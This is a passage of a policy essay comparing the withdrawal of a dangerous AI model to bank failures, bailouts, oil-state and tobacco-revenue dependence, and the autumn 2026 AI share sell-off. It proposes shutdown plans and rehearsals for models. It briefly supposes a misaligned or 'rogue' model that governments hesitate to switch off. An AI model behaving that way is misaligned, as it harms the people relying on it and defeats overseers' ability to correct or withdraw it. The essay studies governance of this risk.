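The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010, the main American reform, requires the largest banks to write living wills, which are plans for going bankrupt without bringing down other firms. A living will describes who owns each part of the bank, what the bank owes and which other firms would lose money if it failed. If regulators don't find the plan credible, they can demand more capital, limit the bank's growth or make it sell parts of its business.

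The Act also gave the FDIC a power called orderly liquidation, which lets it take over a whole financial company, including the parts that aren't banks. The FDIC can keep the company's essential operations going with temporary public funding while shareholders and creditors take the losses. Congress also tried to prevent rescues by barring the Federal Reserve from making emergency loans to a single firm. The Act still allowed lending programmes for the entire banking system, and the Federal Reserve set one up in 2023.

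Zhang argues that 2023 showed the tools for letting a bank fail don't work in a panic. They deal with one firm at a time, when depositors everywhere want reassurance. Officials also can't tell in the first days whether other banks share the same trouble, and they won't risk an untried method when a mistake could put millions of people out of work. Neither the US nor the Swiss government followed the plan it had for its failing bank. Silicon Valley Bank had filed a living will in 2022, and the Swiss regulator had called Credit Suisse's emergency plan "effective and ready to implement" a year before the bank collapsed.

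Silicon Valley Bank is the weaker of these two examples because it had about $200 billion in assets, and in 2018 Congress had raised the threshold for Dodd–Frank living wills to $250 billion. It did file a plan under the FDIC's own rules for large banks. One option in that plan was to sell the whole bank, and the FDIC did sell much of it to First Citizens. The government went beyond an ordinary closure by guaranteeing uninsured deposits and lending to other banks. Credit Suisse is the stronger example because it was the kind of bank the Swiss plans were for. In EDHEC's *Still Too Big to Fail?*, Duffie wrote that it remained to be seen whether governments would have the resolve to make creditors pay when a large bank neared failure. The Swiss made holders of one class of bonds pay and protected most other creditors.

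Zhang proposes that Congress extend the rules to banks just below the largest, so that officials can practice using the tools when less is at stake and people will see them work.

Switzerland has instead tried to make its one remaining giant bank, UBS, safer by requiring more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses first. Current rules require UBS to back its foreign units with capital worth 60% of their value. In September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 to raise this to 90% and require higher-quality capital. UBS says this would cost it $16 billion, and it promised to keep fighting the change, according to Bloomberg's *UBS Vows to Keep Fighting Swiss Capital Push After Vote Defeat*. In November a lower-house committee backed the same figure by 13 votes to 12, and one investor has urged UBS to leave the country, according to Realtid's *Bakslag för UBS*. The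 new rules, meant to prevent another rescue, were still not law more than three years after taxpayers took on risk to help UBS buy its rival.

### Where AI providers differ from banks

A bank rescue can separate the service from the people who endangered it. At Continental, customers kept their accounts while the owners lost their shares and the managers lost their jobs. This wouldn't work for a dangerous AI model, because the model is the service, and new owners would still be running it. New Consensus, a policy group, proposes treating large AI providers as systemically important and turning any that fail into public utilities at the industry's expense. That could help if a developer ran out of money, but public ownership wouldn't fix a misaligned model.

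Officials deciding whether to withdraw an AI system also face a different calculation. A government rescues a bank because it prefers losing 40 to losing 100. Suppose instead that switching off a model causes a loss of 40 through disruption, while leaving it on carries some chance of a disaster with a loss of 1,000. Switching it off is better if that chance is above 4%, since 0.04 × 1,000 = 40. An official who thinks the chance is 10% has no reason to break an earlier promise to withdraw the model, but one who thinks it is 2% will leave it on and may be making a terrible mistake. Rescue bias, the tendency in a crisis to preserve an institution thought indispensable even if it helped cause the crisis, would therefore depend heavily on doubt about the danger, which is much harder to believe in than disruption that is certain and immediate.

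AI providers are large enough to be considered too big to fail. Kurir's figure for GPT-4o's remaining users implies that ChatGPT had roughly 800 million users, more than ten times as many as AIG had customers. But many of them would lose only a convenience, whereas a bank's customers can lose their savings.

Banks owe each other money, so one bank's losses become another's. Withdrawing an AI model stops the businesses built on it, but rival developers gain customers rather than losses. The AI industry's debts do tie it to the financial system, but those ties have more to do with the developer's solvency than with the model's safety.

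For many tasks, customers can also find a substitute, though switching takes some time and money. A business can send its next request to another developer's model if that developer has spare capacity, whereas a depositor can't get frozen savings from another bank. Customers lose this option if a government withdraws every model of a certain kind.

Withdrawing an AI model differs from a bank failure most in speed, since a developer can withdraw a model in minutes, faster than any bank has collapsed. But customers can't start a run on a model, because it works just as well for everyone else when some people stop using it. Fear alone can destroy a sound bank but not a sound AI service, so a government that withdraws one model doesn't need to guarantee all the others to stop a panic. The models would keep working even if investors fled the companies.

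"Too many to fail" may be the closer comparison. Models trained in similar ways could share the same flaw. A regulator could withdraw one flawed model and send its users to a rival, but would find it much harder to withdraw five at once. If Acharya and Yorulmazer's reasoning carries over, small developers would have a reason to copy the leaders' methods, because a flaw that everyone shares is less likely to get any one product withdrawn. Large developers would have more reason to differ, since they could take over the customers of a rival whose model was withdrawn. This is speculation, as developers copy successful methods for many other reasons.

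The American bank closure of 1933 is a precedent for withdrawing a whole class of services. In March of that year, during a nationwide panic, President Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in the country for about a week. Banks then had to apply to reopen, and officials examined each application. The government restored this service, which nearly everyone needed, in stages. It helped that the danger was obvious, since thousands of banks had already failed, and that the closure was meant to save the banks.

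### A living will for an AI service

Moral hazard could also arise in AI. A developer that expects officials to keep an indispensable model running has less reason to spend money on its safety, and customers have less reason to pay for a fallback. In *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*, Leicht suggests that OpenAI is trying to become indispensable in this way and compares it to the East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s because the empire relied on it.

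A government could commit in advance to withdrawing models that prove unsafe. Anthropic has proposed a testing system, modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that fail, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Reversing a release is much harder than blocking it, because a released model already has customers. Developers could also make commitments in advance. A commenter in the forum discussion *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggests that a company should secure the option to shut itself down before it sells shares to the public, since shareholders would be unlikely to agree afterwards.

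A shutdown plan would make either commitment easier to keep. An AI living will could start, like a bank's, with a list of who depends on the service. The list would include how long each hospital or benefits office could manage without the model and what it would use instead. This might be staff, another company's model or an older version from the same developer, although an older version could have the same flaw. The plan would also list every place the model runs, including cloud companies' computers, and who can switch off each copy. Developers use their own models to write code and run their systems, so they would need a way to shut a model down without relying on it.

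Herstatt's closure suggests that the plan should also specify the hour, so that jobs already under way can finish if the danger allows it. The plan could set aside money for refunds and, following the example of 1933, state which tests the model must pass before it returns. A regulator that found the plan unconvincing could stop the developer from taking on additional essential customers until the plan improved.

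Credit Suisse had an approved plan too, so Zhang's point about practice applies here. Developers get some practice by regularly retiring old models, but they usually give notice and have a newer model ready. A government could rehearse under harder conditions by having a developer switch off a minor model for a day without warning its customers. It could then check whether the customers' substitutes worked.

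## How exposed are investors to AI, and has a rescue already begun?

Companies linked to AI make up nearly half the value of the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, according to a JPMorgan estimate cited by the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026). Officials deciding whether to withdraw a major model therefore have to consider the stock market too. In November 2026, during a steep fall in AI shares, President Trump pressed the chipmaker Nvidia to take back a chief executive who had resigned days earlier. Critics called this the AI industry's first bailout.

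### Who would lose money

Narrower definitions of an AI company give a lower share. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a report by the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute, counts only the eight most valuable American technology companies, which made up 36% of the S&P 500 in March 2026. At the peak of the dot-com boom, the top eight made up 15%. About 60% of Americans own shares. Many own them through index funds, which buy every company in an index, so they have invested in AI without choosing to.

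These savers would lose little from the withdrawal of one model, because their funds also own shares in rival developers that would pick up some of the customers. They would lose much more if a government withdrew a whole class of models. They also face Olson's problem, since a few hundred dollars each is too little to justify a lobbying campaign. Governments worry about them anyway, because they vote and because they spend more when their shares rise. *Progress and peril*, from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, notes this effect on spending.

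Lenders' exposure is harder to trace. Data centre builders borrow from banks, bond investors and private credit funds, which lend outside the banking system. Ramzanali (2026) points out in *After the AI Crash* that private credit funds invest money from pension schemes, life insurers and retirement accounts. The same person may therefore own AI shares and, through a pension, part of a loan to a data centre builder.

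Some banks are trying to reduce their exposure to AI. HSBC sold about $300 million of debt from an $18 billion data centre project in New Mexico for roughly 85 cents on the dollar, according to Daniel Horowitz, a conservative podcast host who opposes a bailout. Banks as a group still look fairly safe. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) tested how they would cope with an energy shock, higher inflation and a fall in AI shares all at once, and found they would "remain broadly resilient", according to Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns*.

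Investors who borrow to buy shares are more fragile, because a fall in prices can force them to sell, which pushes prices down further. According to Realtid's *IMF*, this happened in July 2026 to Situational Awareness, a hedge fund with large bets on AI.

Even rich companies now borrow to build data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle planned about $700 billion of capital spending for 2026, by Ramzanali's count. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than the $42.3 billion of cash its business brought in. It still had $265.1 billion in cash and securities, so it could survive losses that would ruin a smaller company. The largest data centre operators now issue 10% of the world's investment-grade bonds, the safer kind of corporate debt, up from less than 1% in 2024.

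Estimates of how much the American economy depends on this spending vary widely. Ramzanali cites a figure of more than 90% of growth in the first half of 2025, while later that year David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, put the share at half. The estimates depend partly on how economists treat imported chips, which count as investment but add nothing to American output. In the IMF's scenario for a disappointing AI industry, the damage is fairly mild, with world output 0.4% lower by 2028, although the Fund warns that debt could make it worse.

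### Following a dollar through a circular deal

Some of the industry's money comes from its own suppliers. In a circular deal, a company that sells chips or computing power invests in an AI company, which promises to buy from the investor. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) summarises the IMF's review of 14 such deals since 2023. The deals involved about $300 billion in equity (money paid for shares), $650 billion in debt and $1.4 trillion in promised purchases.

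Nvidia, for example, put $30 billion into an OpenAI funding round that closed in March 2026, and OpenAI committed to five gigawatts of computing capacity on Nvidia's systems, according to the German market report *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026). A dollar of that investment might return to Nvidia. OpenAI would give Nvidia a dollar's worth of shares and pay the dollar to a cloud company for computing power. The cloud company would use its contract with OpenAI to borrow more money, and would buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia would then have its dollar back as sales revenue and still own the shares. In its latest quarter, Nvidia made a profit of about 56 cents on each dollar of sales, and it can invest that profit in another customer.

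None of this is improper in itself, and suppliers have long lent money to their customers, but Ramzanali thinks it is new for suppliers to buy shares in customers on this scale. Nvidia's money covers only a small part of what OpenAI has promised to buy. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that a gigawatt of capacity costs about $50 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Computing Deals Pass Trillion Dollar Mark*. At that price, five gigawatts would cost $250 billion, more than eight times what Nvidia invested. The rest has to come from OpenAI's customers, other investors and lenders.

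If OpenAI's customers stopped paying, Nvidia's OpenAI shares would fall in value and OpenAI would order fewer chips. Nvidia has also given guarantees worth up to $118 billion, according to Horowitz, and some of the companies it guarantees might be in trouble at the same time. The IMF calls this "wrong-way risk" because the investments lose value "precisely when future revenue streams tied to them are impaired" (quoted in Common Dreams' *IMF Warns of Debt-Fueled AI Spending*). The companies that received the investment owe about $320 billion of the debt in the 14 deals, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026), and they are usually the weaker partners. The Bank for International Settlements warned in June that companies often disclose the terms of such deals poorly and may have pledged the same asset to several lenders, according to Quartz (2026).

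The IMF grew more worried during 2026. In October 2025 its then chief economist said that AI companies relied mainly on equity, so a fall in their shares need not spread through the financial system. In April 2026 the IMF still thought circular financing had only a modest effect on stability. By November its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, described a world economy "standing on one leg", according to Daily Tribune's *IMF* (2026). She put circular financing at slightly more than $1 trillion, about two-thirds of it debt. That total is roughly the combined equity and debt from the 14 deals. But she also called the recent market falls orderly.

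These deals give companies a financial reason to oppose withdrawing a model, even if they never use it. If OpenAI had to switch off its main model, its suppliers would want the model restored because OpenAI needs the revenue to pay them. The analyst Gil Luria told the Financial Times in 2025 that many big companies now had "skin in the game" with OpenAI.

### Promises not to pay

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for the company's borrowing, meaning a promise to cover lenders' losses. She retracted the idea within a day. Sacks replied that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He said the United States had at least five leading developers and added, "If one fails, others will take its place." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then said that his company would neither need nor seek a bailout, according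 to Quartz.

Senator Elizabeth Warren was not convinced. In a letter of 27 October, OpenAI had asked the White House for loan guarantees and access to tax credits, and she suspected it of deliberately entangling itself with the economy so that the government would have to step in. Leicht thinks some of these requests, such as support for chip manufacturing, were sensible policies that critics mistook for a bailout. In his view, OpenAI wanted people to think it was too big to fail more than it wanted an actual rescue. That impression reassures investors and makes politicians nervous about ending policies that help AI companies. Friar's remark undermined it by forcing the White House to rule out a bailout.

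A few weeks later Sacks wrote that a reversal in AI investment would risk a recession and added, "We can't afford to go backwards." A lender who read this could reasonably trust his earlier promise less, even though the two statements don't contradict each other.

Opponents of a bailout tried to prepare Congress before any crisis. In March 2026 Ramzanali proposed letting AI companies and their lenders take their losses while the government expanded unemployment insurance. He also proposed turning data centres that had lost their value early into a public computing service. If Congress helped companies anyway, he wanted the public to get something in return, such as shares. Matthew Scherer's report for the Open Markets Institute rebuts the arguments he expects companies to make. He argues that an AI company's collapse would not spread through the financial system as a bank's can. The IMF's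 work on circular deals makes this less certain than he suggests, although its bank tests support him.

In October, two House Democrats drafted a resolution on failing AI companies: Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus, and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the Financial Services Committee. Congress would refuse "any additional funds or exceptional regulatory support" to companies that face collapse because of stress in the AI market, and would help the people harmed instead. Casar and Waters had not introduced the resolution when the American Prospect revealed it on 28 October, according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself'*. Casar wants a vote early in the new Congress. The resolution would mainly put members on record. It would not be binding, so in a crisis Congress could abandon it about as easily as earlier promises about banks.

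### The sell-off of autumn 2026

AI shares began to fall soon after the Nasdaq, a share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October 2026. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates in September, which made borrowing to build data centres more expensive. Democrats then won both houses of Congress after promising tougher regulation, according to NHPR's *The AI boom had a really bad week*. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) links a sell-off in which the S&P 500 fell 4.4% to votes for limits on data centres.

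A scandal at Nvidia made things worse. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted an affair with Alice Huang, an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. American officials suspected her of working for Chinese intelligence, though nobody has proved it. Investigators were already asking how Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. Five days later the board's chairman indicated that the company did not intend to bring him back, according to Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*.

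Investors hoped that Anthropic's flotation on 19 November, the largest ever, would revive the market. The shares started at $83 and reached $115.10 that day, but closed at $88.91 the next. Nvidia fell 14% on that second day, despite having just reported strong results. Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, calculates that Nvidia had lost 47.5% since 6 October and the S&P 500 11.6%. Nvidia made up about 8% of the index in October, so its shares account for roughly a third of the index's fall (0.08 × 47.5 = 3.8 percentage points).

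Companies that build data centres with borrowed money were in the most trouble. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and has Nvidia as an investor, owes about $50 billion. By 25 November, investors wanted a yield of almost 18% to hold some of its bonds, according to CNA (2026). Insuring $1 million of its debt against default cost about $131,000 a year, according to figures Horowitz cites.

### The President and Nvidia's chief executive

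On Sunday 22 November, Trump publicly urged Nvidia to take Huang back. Vice President JD Vance lobbied board members, and officials assured the company that Huang's return posed no security risk. The board voted unanimously to reinstate him the next day. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump told CNBC, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO*. Trump also said that the previous week's stock market fall had "probably" affected his thinking.

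Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day, adding $952 billion to the company's value, and the S&P 500 rose 4.7%. The table shows what happened next, with approximate prices calculated from the percentage changes in news reports.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Nvidia's share price |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Record high | $239.24 |
| 20 November | AI shares plunge while Huang is out of office | About $125.50 |
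| 23 November | The board reinstates Huang | $165.05 |
| 3 December | Senators question Huang about China | $150.57 |
| 4 December | Investors react to weak revenue at OpenAI | About $138 during trading |

Robert Reich, a former labour secretary, said the intervention showed that officials considered Huang and Nvidia too big to fail. Axios reporter Zachary Basu called it "a de facto bailout of the AI industry", and a source told Axios that people close to Trump also saw it that way. Trump also had personal reasons to act. He is a friend of Huang's and owned Nvidia shares that, according to Common Dreams, earned him up to $15 million that Monday.

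But the government didn't lend Nvidia money or buy its shares. Nvidia didn't need the money, having made a profit of $65.3 billion in its latest quarter. A commentary in Hindustan Times calls the episode a bailout of one man. It points out that the market had fallen only to about where it began the year, and that Anthropic had completed its record flotation while Huang was away. Kathleen Day, a lecturer at Johns Hopkins Carey Business School, said that Huang's reinstatement was only meant to give the stock market a short-term boost and compared it to "wallpapering over mold".

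AI shares were falling again within two days. Anthropic traded as low as $73.85 on 25 November, 11% below its flotation price. Nvidia's shares fell 8.3% on 4 December (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia plunges 8.3% as AI stocks trigger fresh Wall Street sell-off*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion, about 20% below its internal target (NDTV Profit, *Double Whammy?*, 2026). Nvidia's shares were still about 10% above their price before Huang's return, though nobody can tell how much of that gain was due to Trump.

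"Bailout" is too strong a word for the intervention if it means spending public money. The President admitted that he acted partly to support share prices, so the intervention is good evidence that he will put pressure on a private company partly for that reason. It is much weaker evidence that he would get Congress to pay for a rescue, which would be slower and less popular.

### Overt and covert bailouts

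Cheryl Block, a law professor who wrote after the American savings-and-loan crisis of the 1980s, distinguished two kinds of bailout. In an overt bailout, the government openly gives a struggling company money, buys its shares or guarantees its loans. In a covert bailout, it helps in ways that hide its purpose and who benefits, such as lower taxes, looser rules or protection from competition. Huang's reinstatement fits neither description well. Trump boasted about it, so it was hardly covert, but he provided influence over a board rather than financial support.

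Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, apply Block's idea to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which the Senate passed in November 2026 and sent to the House. The bill would help developers build data centres and their power supplies. They concede that it does not explicitly require taxpayers to rescue AI companies. Their case depends largely on a provision about electricity costs that requires a utility to obtain "reasonable financial assurances" that it can recover the cost of new infrastructure from a data centre's owner or operator.

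They object that the builder doesn't have to pay in advance, and that the legal owner is often a shell company with few assets. If the shell company went bankrupt, the utility's other customers could have to pay for power lines that nobody needed. Several of the companies that built internet cables during the dot-com boom failed, which is a worrying precedent.

How much the provision protects households depends on which assurances regulators accept as reasonable. A cash deposit or a guarantee from a rich parent company would protect them, but a shell company's promise would not. Requiring assurances also burdens builders wherever utilities now ask for less. Block's covert bailouts are aimed at struggling companies, whereas permits help healthy builders too and don't pay anyone's debts. The quoted wording therefore supports the claim that the public could bear some of the losses if a data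 centre's owner failed, but it doesn't show that the bill is a bailout.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer give better examples outside the bill. The financial regulator signalled in the summer of 2026 that some data centre debt would not be subject to important rules, which makes the debt easier to sell to investors across the financial system. On 12 November the White House urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents. This could affect withdrawal directly, because a developer has less reason to switch off a model if it doesn't have to pay for the damage the model does.

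### Would a government that props up shares still withdraw a model?

A government that has supported AI shares would undo some of that support by withdrawing a popular model. Its officials may also find it awkward to restrict a company they have just praised. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang a "Great Patriot and National Treasure" when Huang returned. The Hindustan Times commentary asks what would happen to AI companies' elaborate safeguards if AI "went rogue", given that a modest fall in the market was enough to overturn the Nvidia board's decision.

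Withdrawing one model might well cause less alarm than the Nvidia scandal did. If a developer makes up 2% of the S&P 500 and loses half its value when its model goes offline, the index falls by about 1%, or less if rival developers gain. Trump intervened only after the index had fallen more than ten times as far, though a single case can't establish how large a fall a president will tolerate. Withdrawing a whole class of models would be far more frightening, because it would threaten Nvidia's sales and the data centres' lenders at the same time.

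Sacks's argument against a bailout also supports withdrawing a single model. If other developers can replace a developer that fails, they can also replace a model that is withdrawn. Leicht doubts that the industry could lose OpenAI so easily, because so many companies have deals with it and investors treat it as a stand-in for AI in general. His objection applies less to a short withdrawal that leaves OpenAI in business.

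A government that supports a company's shares can still restrict its business. On the day Huang returned, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed on a list of companies that American firms will probably be unable to supply. By early December, Trump had told the New York Times that he could withdraw his support for Huang if new facts emerged, according to *Nvidia Aktie* (2026). Megaspeed matters far less to the market than a leading AI model, so this is only modest reassurance.

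A deeper bust might make withdrawal easier by weakening the industry's influence. Leicht argues that governments rescue companies for their jobs or strategic value, not their stock market value. The American carmakers rescued in 2008 and 2009 employed many voters in Michigan, a politically important state, and Lockheed, rescued in 1971, made weapons. OpenAI employs comparatively few people, mostly in California, where elections are rarely close. Its strategic value depends on what people expect AI to become, and a crash would lower those expectations. Other companies could also take over its data centres. Leicht is writing about bailouts, but officials who no longer believe a company is indispensable should also find it easier to switch off its model.

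In a bust, however, a developer that is running out of money will fight hard to keep its only profitable model, and it may cut spending on safety. If some developers go bankrupt, customers will have fewer alternatives when a government withdraws a surviving developer's model.

The industry's influence may also rise before it falls. Trump stepped in during the sell-off, when Nvidia was still worth about $3 trillion and investors feared further losses. Officials may be least willing to withdraw a model in weeks like those. If they ordered the withdrawal a year later, after investors had taken their losses, it might cost investors much less.

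## What changes when governments depend on AI for revenue?

The American government owned no part of Nvidia when President Trump pressed its board to take back Jensen Huang. A government that relied on AI companies for part of its revenue, through taxes or dividends, would have its own budget to protect as well. Political scientists have studied a similar dependence in countries that rely on oil revenue, and their work has produced two claims. The first is that such a government needs its citizens less, so it listens to them less. The second is that it will defend its source of revenue. The second matters more for withdrawal, because it could be true even of a government that is fully responsive to its voters, if those voters like what the money buys.

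### States that live on oil

In 1970, writing about Iran, the economist Hossein Mahdavy described rentier states, whose income comes largely from a resource and little from taxing their population's work. Pumping oil takes few workers, so most people do nothing to earn the money the government receives. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed the idea in *The Rentier State* (1987). People can demand a say in government when it needs them to work and pay taxes, but a government with oil money can hand out benefits and ask little of people except that they not oppose it.

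The political scientist Michael Ross tested this in 2001 on 113 countries and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. He suggested three reasons: low taxes and generous spending weaken the demand for accountability, oil pays for police and soldiers, and an oil economy can grow without the educated, specialised workforce that has pressed for democracy elsewhere. In a later review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), he claimed robust evidence for the narrower conclusion that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

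Oil-rich countries may have been undemocratic even without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, argue that earlier studies mistook lasting differences between countries for effects of oil. They followed each country over time, with data going back to 1800, and found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. Andersen and Ross reply that the harm began only after the 1970s, when governments in developing countries captured oil income that foreign companies had been keeping. If so, the effect depends on how much of the money reaches the government, and most AI revenue currently goes to private companies.

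Governments with similar wealth also use it very differently. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both earned a little over $8,000 per person from natural resources. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers share the money when they have reason to fear a revolt.

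Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. It saves much of the income in a fund now worth $2.2 trillion, which contributes more to the national budget than oil earnings do, according to Hill and Menke in *El fondo soberano que Estados Unidos necesita*. Norwegians still pay substantial income taxes and still control their government. Norway is good evidence that resource money need not weaken citizens' control over the state. It is less reassuring about whether a state will protect the industry that provides the money, since Norway has taxed carbon emissions since 1991 but continues to license new oil exploration.

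### From oil to AI

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies the theory to AI that can replace human labour. Its argument has four steps, some much stronger than others.

The scenario's first step is that AI and robots become better and cheaper than people at nearly all work. This has not happened, and the later steps depend on it. A LessWrong forum commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* objects that the scenario seems to need AI progress to stop at a convenient point, where AI can do every job but is not yet dangerous.

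Second, governments come to depend on taxes from AI companies and the firms that use AI, because few people earn wages. Drago and Laine suggest checking this by comparing AI's share of government revenue with oil's share in oil-producing countries. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia 75%, while corporate taxes of all kinds provided 11.5% of the average rich country's revenue in 2022. If AI's share in other countries approaches the oil producers' levels, the theory becomes more relevant. But the shift isn't automatic, because an AI company can report its profits in another country, while an oil field can't move. A government could therefore lose its income taxes and fail to replace them.

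Third, governments stop paying for schools, health care and benefits, since educated and healthy citizens no longer bring in revenue. This step of the argument is weakest for democracies, where governments already spend heavily on pensioners because they vote, even though most will never work again. Drago and Laine accept that good democratic institutions could prevent the curse, and cite Norway, but they doubt that many countries can copy it.

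Fourth, citizens can't regain their influence. Strikes don't work when nobody needs the strikers' labor, and AI surveillance and armed drones could put down the revolts that rulers in the Gulf once feared. This is plausible for a dictatorship that has already taken the first three steps. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho calls a similar danger a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be very bad.

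A government could come to defend AI revenue simply because it had got used to the money, even while its citizens still worked, voted and paid taxes. This happened in American states with cigarette revenue.

### How the states came to share in cigarette sales

In 1998 the four largest American tobacco companies settled lawsuits that 46 states had brought to recover the cost of treating smokers. The companies agreed to restrict their marketing and to pay the states every year, forever. Officials expected the payments to total about $206 billion by 2025. The law professor Andrew Haile points out in *Sin Taxes* (2011) that the settlement works much like a tax on cigarettes, because the companies raised their prices to cover it.

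The payments depend mainly on how many cigarettes the companies ship. They also rise with inflation, by at least 3% a year, according to the New York City Comptroller's *Up in Smoke*. Suppose a state is due $100 million, and shipments then fall by 10% in a year of low inflation. Leaving aside smaller adjustments, it receives about

$100 million × 0.90 × 1.03 = $92.7 million.

The state therefore loses money when its residents quit smoking, although it also saves some of the cost of treating them later.

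Several attorneys general had said the settlement money should go to public health. Between 2000 and 2005, the states put 30% of it into health and 3.5% into tobacco control, according to federal auditors cited by Haile. They used 23% to fill holes in their budgets and spent some of the rest on roads and schools, so even people who had never smoked came to rely on cigarette sales for public services. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026) calculates that states will still spend only 3.4% of this year's $21.7 billion from the settlement and tobacco taxes on preventing smoking and helping people quit.

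Jayawardhana, Bradford and colleagues (2014), in *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, examined all 50 states and Washington, D.C., in four years between 1999 and 2006. When a state's settlement payment per resident rose, its tobacco control tended to weaken. This association is consistent with states protecting their income, but legislators may have neglected tobacco control for other reasons.

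### The appeal bond of 2003

In March 2003 an Illinois judge, Nicholas Byron, ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes. To appeal, the company had to post a $12 billion bond to guarantee that the smokers would be paid if it lost again. Philip Morris warned that posting the bond might leave it unable to make the $2.6 billion payment it owed the states on 15 April.

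On 7 April the attorneys general of 37 states and territories asked Byron to set a bond that would not endanger the payments. Christine Gregoire of Washington, who announced the request, denied trying "to bail out big tobacco" and said she wanted to keep taxpayers from having to pay for treating smokers again, according to the Washington State Office of the Attorney General. The attorneys general also told Philip Morris they would sue if it missed the payment, as California Healthline's *States File Brief To Lower Philip Morris’ Appeals Bond in Illinois Decision* reported.

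A week later Byron cut the bond to $6.8 billion, and Philip Morris said it would pay the states on time. Most of the new bond was a $6 billion loan note from Philip Morris's parent company, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Judge Slashes Philip Morris' Appeal Bond*. The smokers' lawyer complained that this might not cover what his clients were owed. An appeals court ruled that Byron had no authority to reduce the bond, but the Illinois Supreme Court restored the lower figure in September, as the newspaper reported in *Court Slashes $12-Billion Bond for Philip Morris*. In 2005 the same court overturned the verdict.

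Gregoire's defence has some merit. The attorneys general didn't ask the judge to change the verdict, and a bankrupt Philip Morris might have paid the smokers nothing. But five years earlier these states had been suing the company, and now they were asking a court to weaken the protection of 1.1 million smokers in Illinois because their own budgets were at risk. They had also taken the company at its word, which is why Maine's attorney general refused to sign, according to an editorial in the Bangor Daily News. The editorial noted that Philip Morris's parent had earned more than $11 billion the year before.

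If a government ordered an AI developer to withdraw its main model, the developer could make a similar threat by saying that it could no longer pay its taxes or the dividends on public shares. Officials would have little time to check the claim, and they might not want to risk losing the revenue.

The states kept raising cigarette taxes, which discourage smoking, and sixteen did so in 2009 alone. Cigarette shipments fell 62%, from 442 billion in 1999 to 166 billion in 2024. The case therefore doesn't show that the states protected smoking itself. They tolerated a slow loss of settlement money but tried to prevent a sudden one, and an emergency withdrawal of an AI model would be sudden.

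### What happened when states sold bonds

Many states did not want to wait for the yearly tobacco payments, so they sold their rights to shell companies, which borrowed from investors and used the tobacco money to repay them. These sales loosened the states' legal ties to the tobacco companies because, under the usual bond terms, the state owed investors nothing if the tobacco money ran out. Haile therefore recommends such sales as a way for states to free themselves from the industry.

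As evidence, he notes that seven states that did not join the 2003 request had sold some or all of their payments. This evidence is weak, because two of the seven, Connecticut and Illinois, are missing from his own list of states that sold bonds, and Gregoire's Washington is on it.

In practice, some states kept part of the risk. For some of their bonds, California and New York promised that the governor would ask the legislature to make up any shortfall. States that hoped to borrow more also needed investors to trust the tobacco companies. During the dispute, credit-rating firms downgraded $18 billion of tobacco bonds, and California had to postpone a $2.3 billion bond sale it was counting on to reduce its deficit.

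Local governments have since treated their investors differently. New York City's bond company now repays investors partly with revenue that would otherwise go to the city. Neighbouring Nassau County's bond company left its investors with the risk that smokers would quit, as the contracts intended. It missed a $36 million payment in June 2026, the first default in the $80 billion tobacco bond market, according to The Star's *Default shakes a US$80bil corner of Muni Market* (2026). The Bond Buyer's *Tobacco bonds see first default after Nassau County skips principal payment* reported that its bonds then traded as low as 52 cents on the dollar.

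A government could sell its future AI revenue in the same way, and would then lose less if it withdrew a model. But the bondholders would have more to lose, and Olson would expect such a small group to lobby harder than taxpayers.

### How much AI pays governments now

California is probably the American state whose revenue is most exposed to AI, though no government depends on AI the way Saudi Arabia depends on oil. California gets most of its general revenue from personal income tax, much of it paid by its richest residents, and it taxes capital gains like wages. Many technology employees receive part of their pay in shares, so the state's income rises and falls with the stock market. After the dot-com crash, its revenue from capital gains and stock options fell by roughly two-thirds in two years.

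California therefore has more reason to worry about a general fall in AI shares than about the loss of one model. Even so, in 2025 it passed one of the first American laws on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

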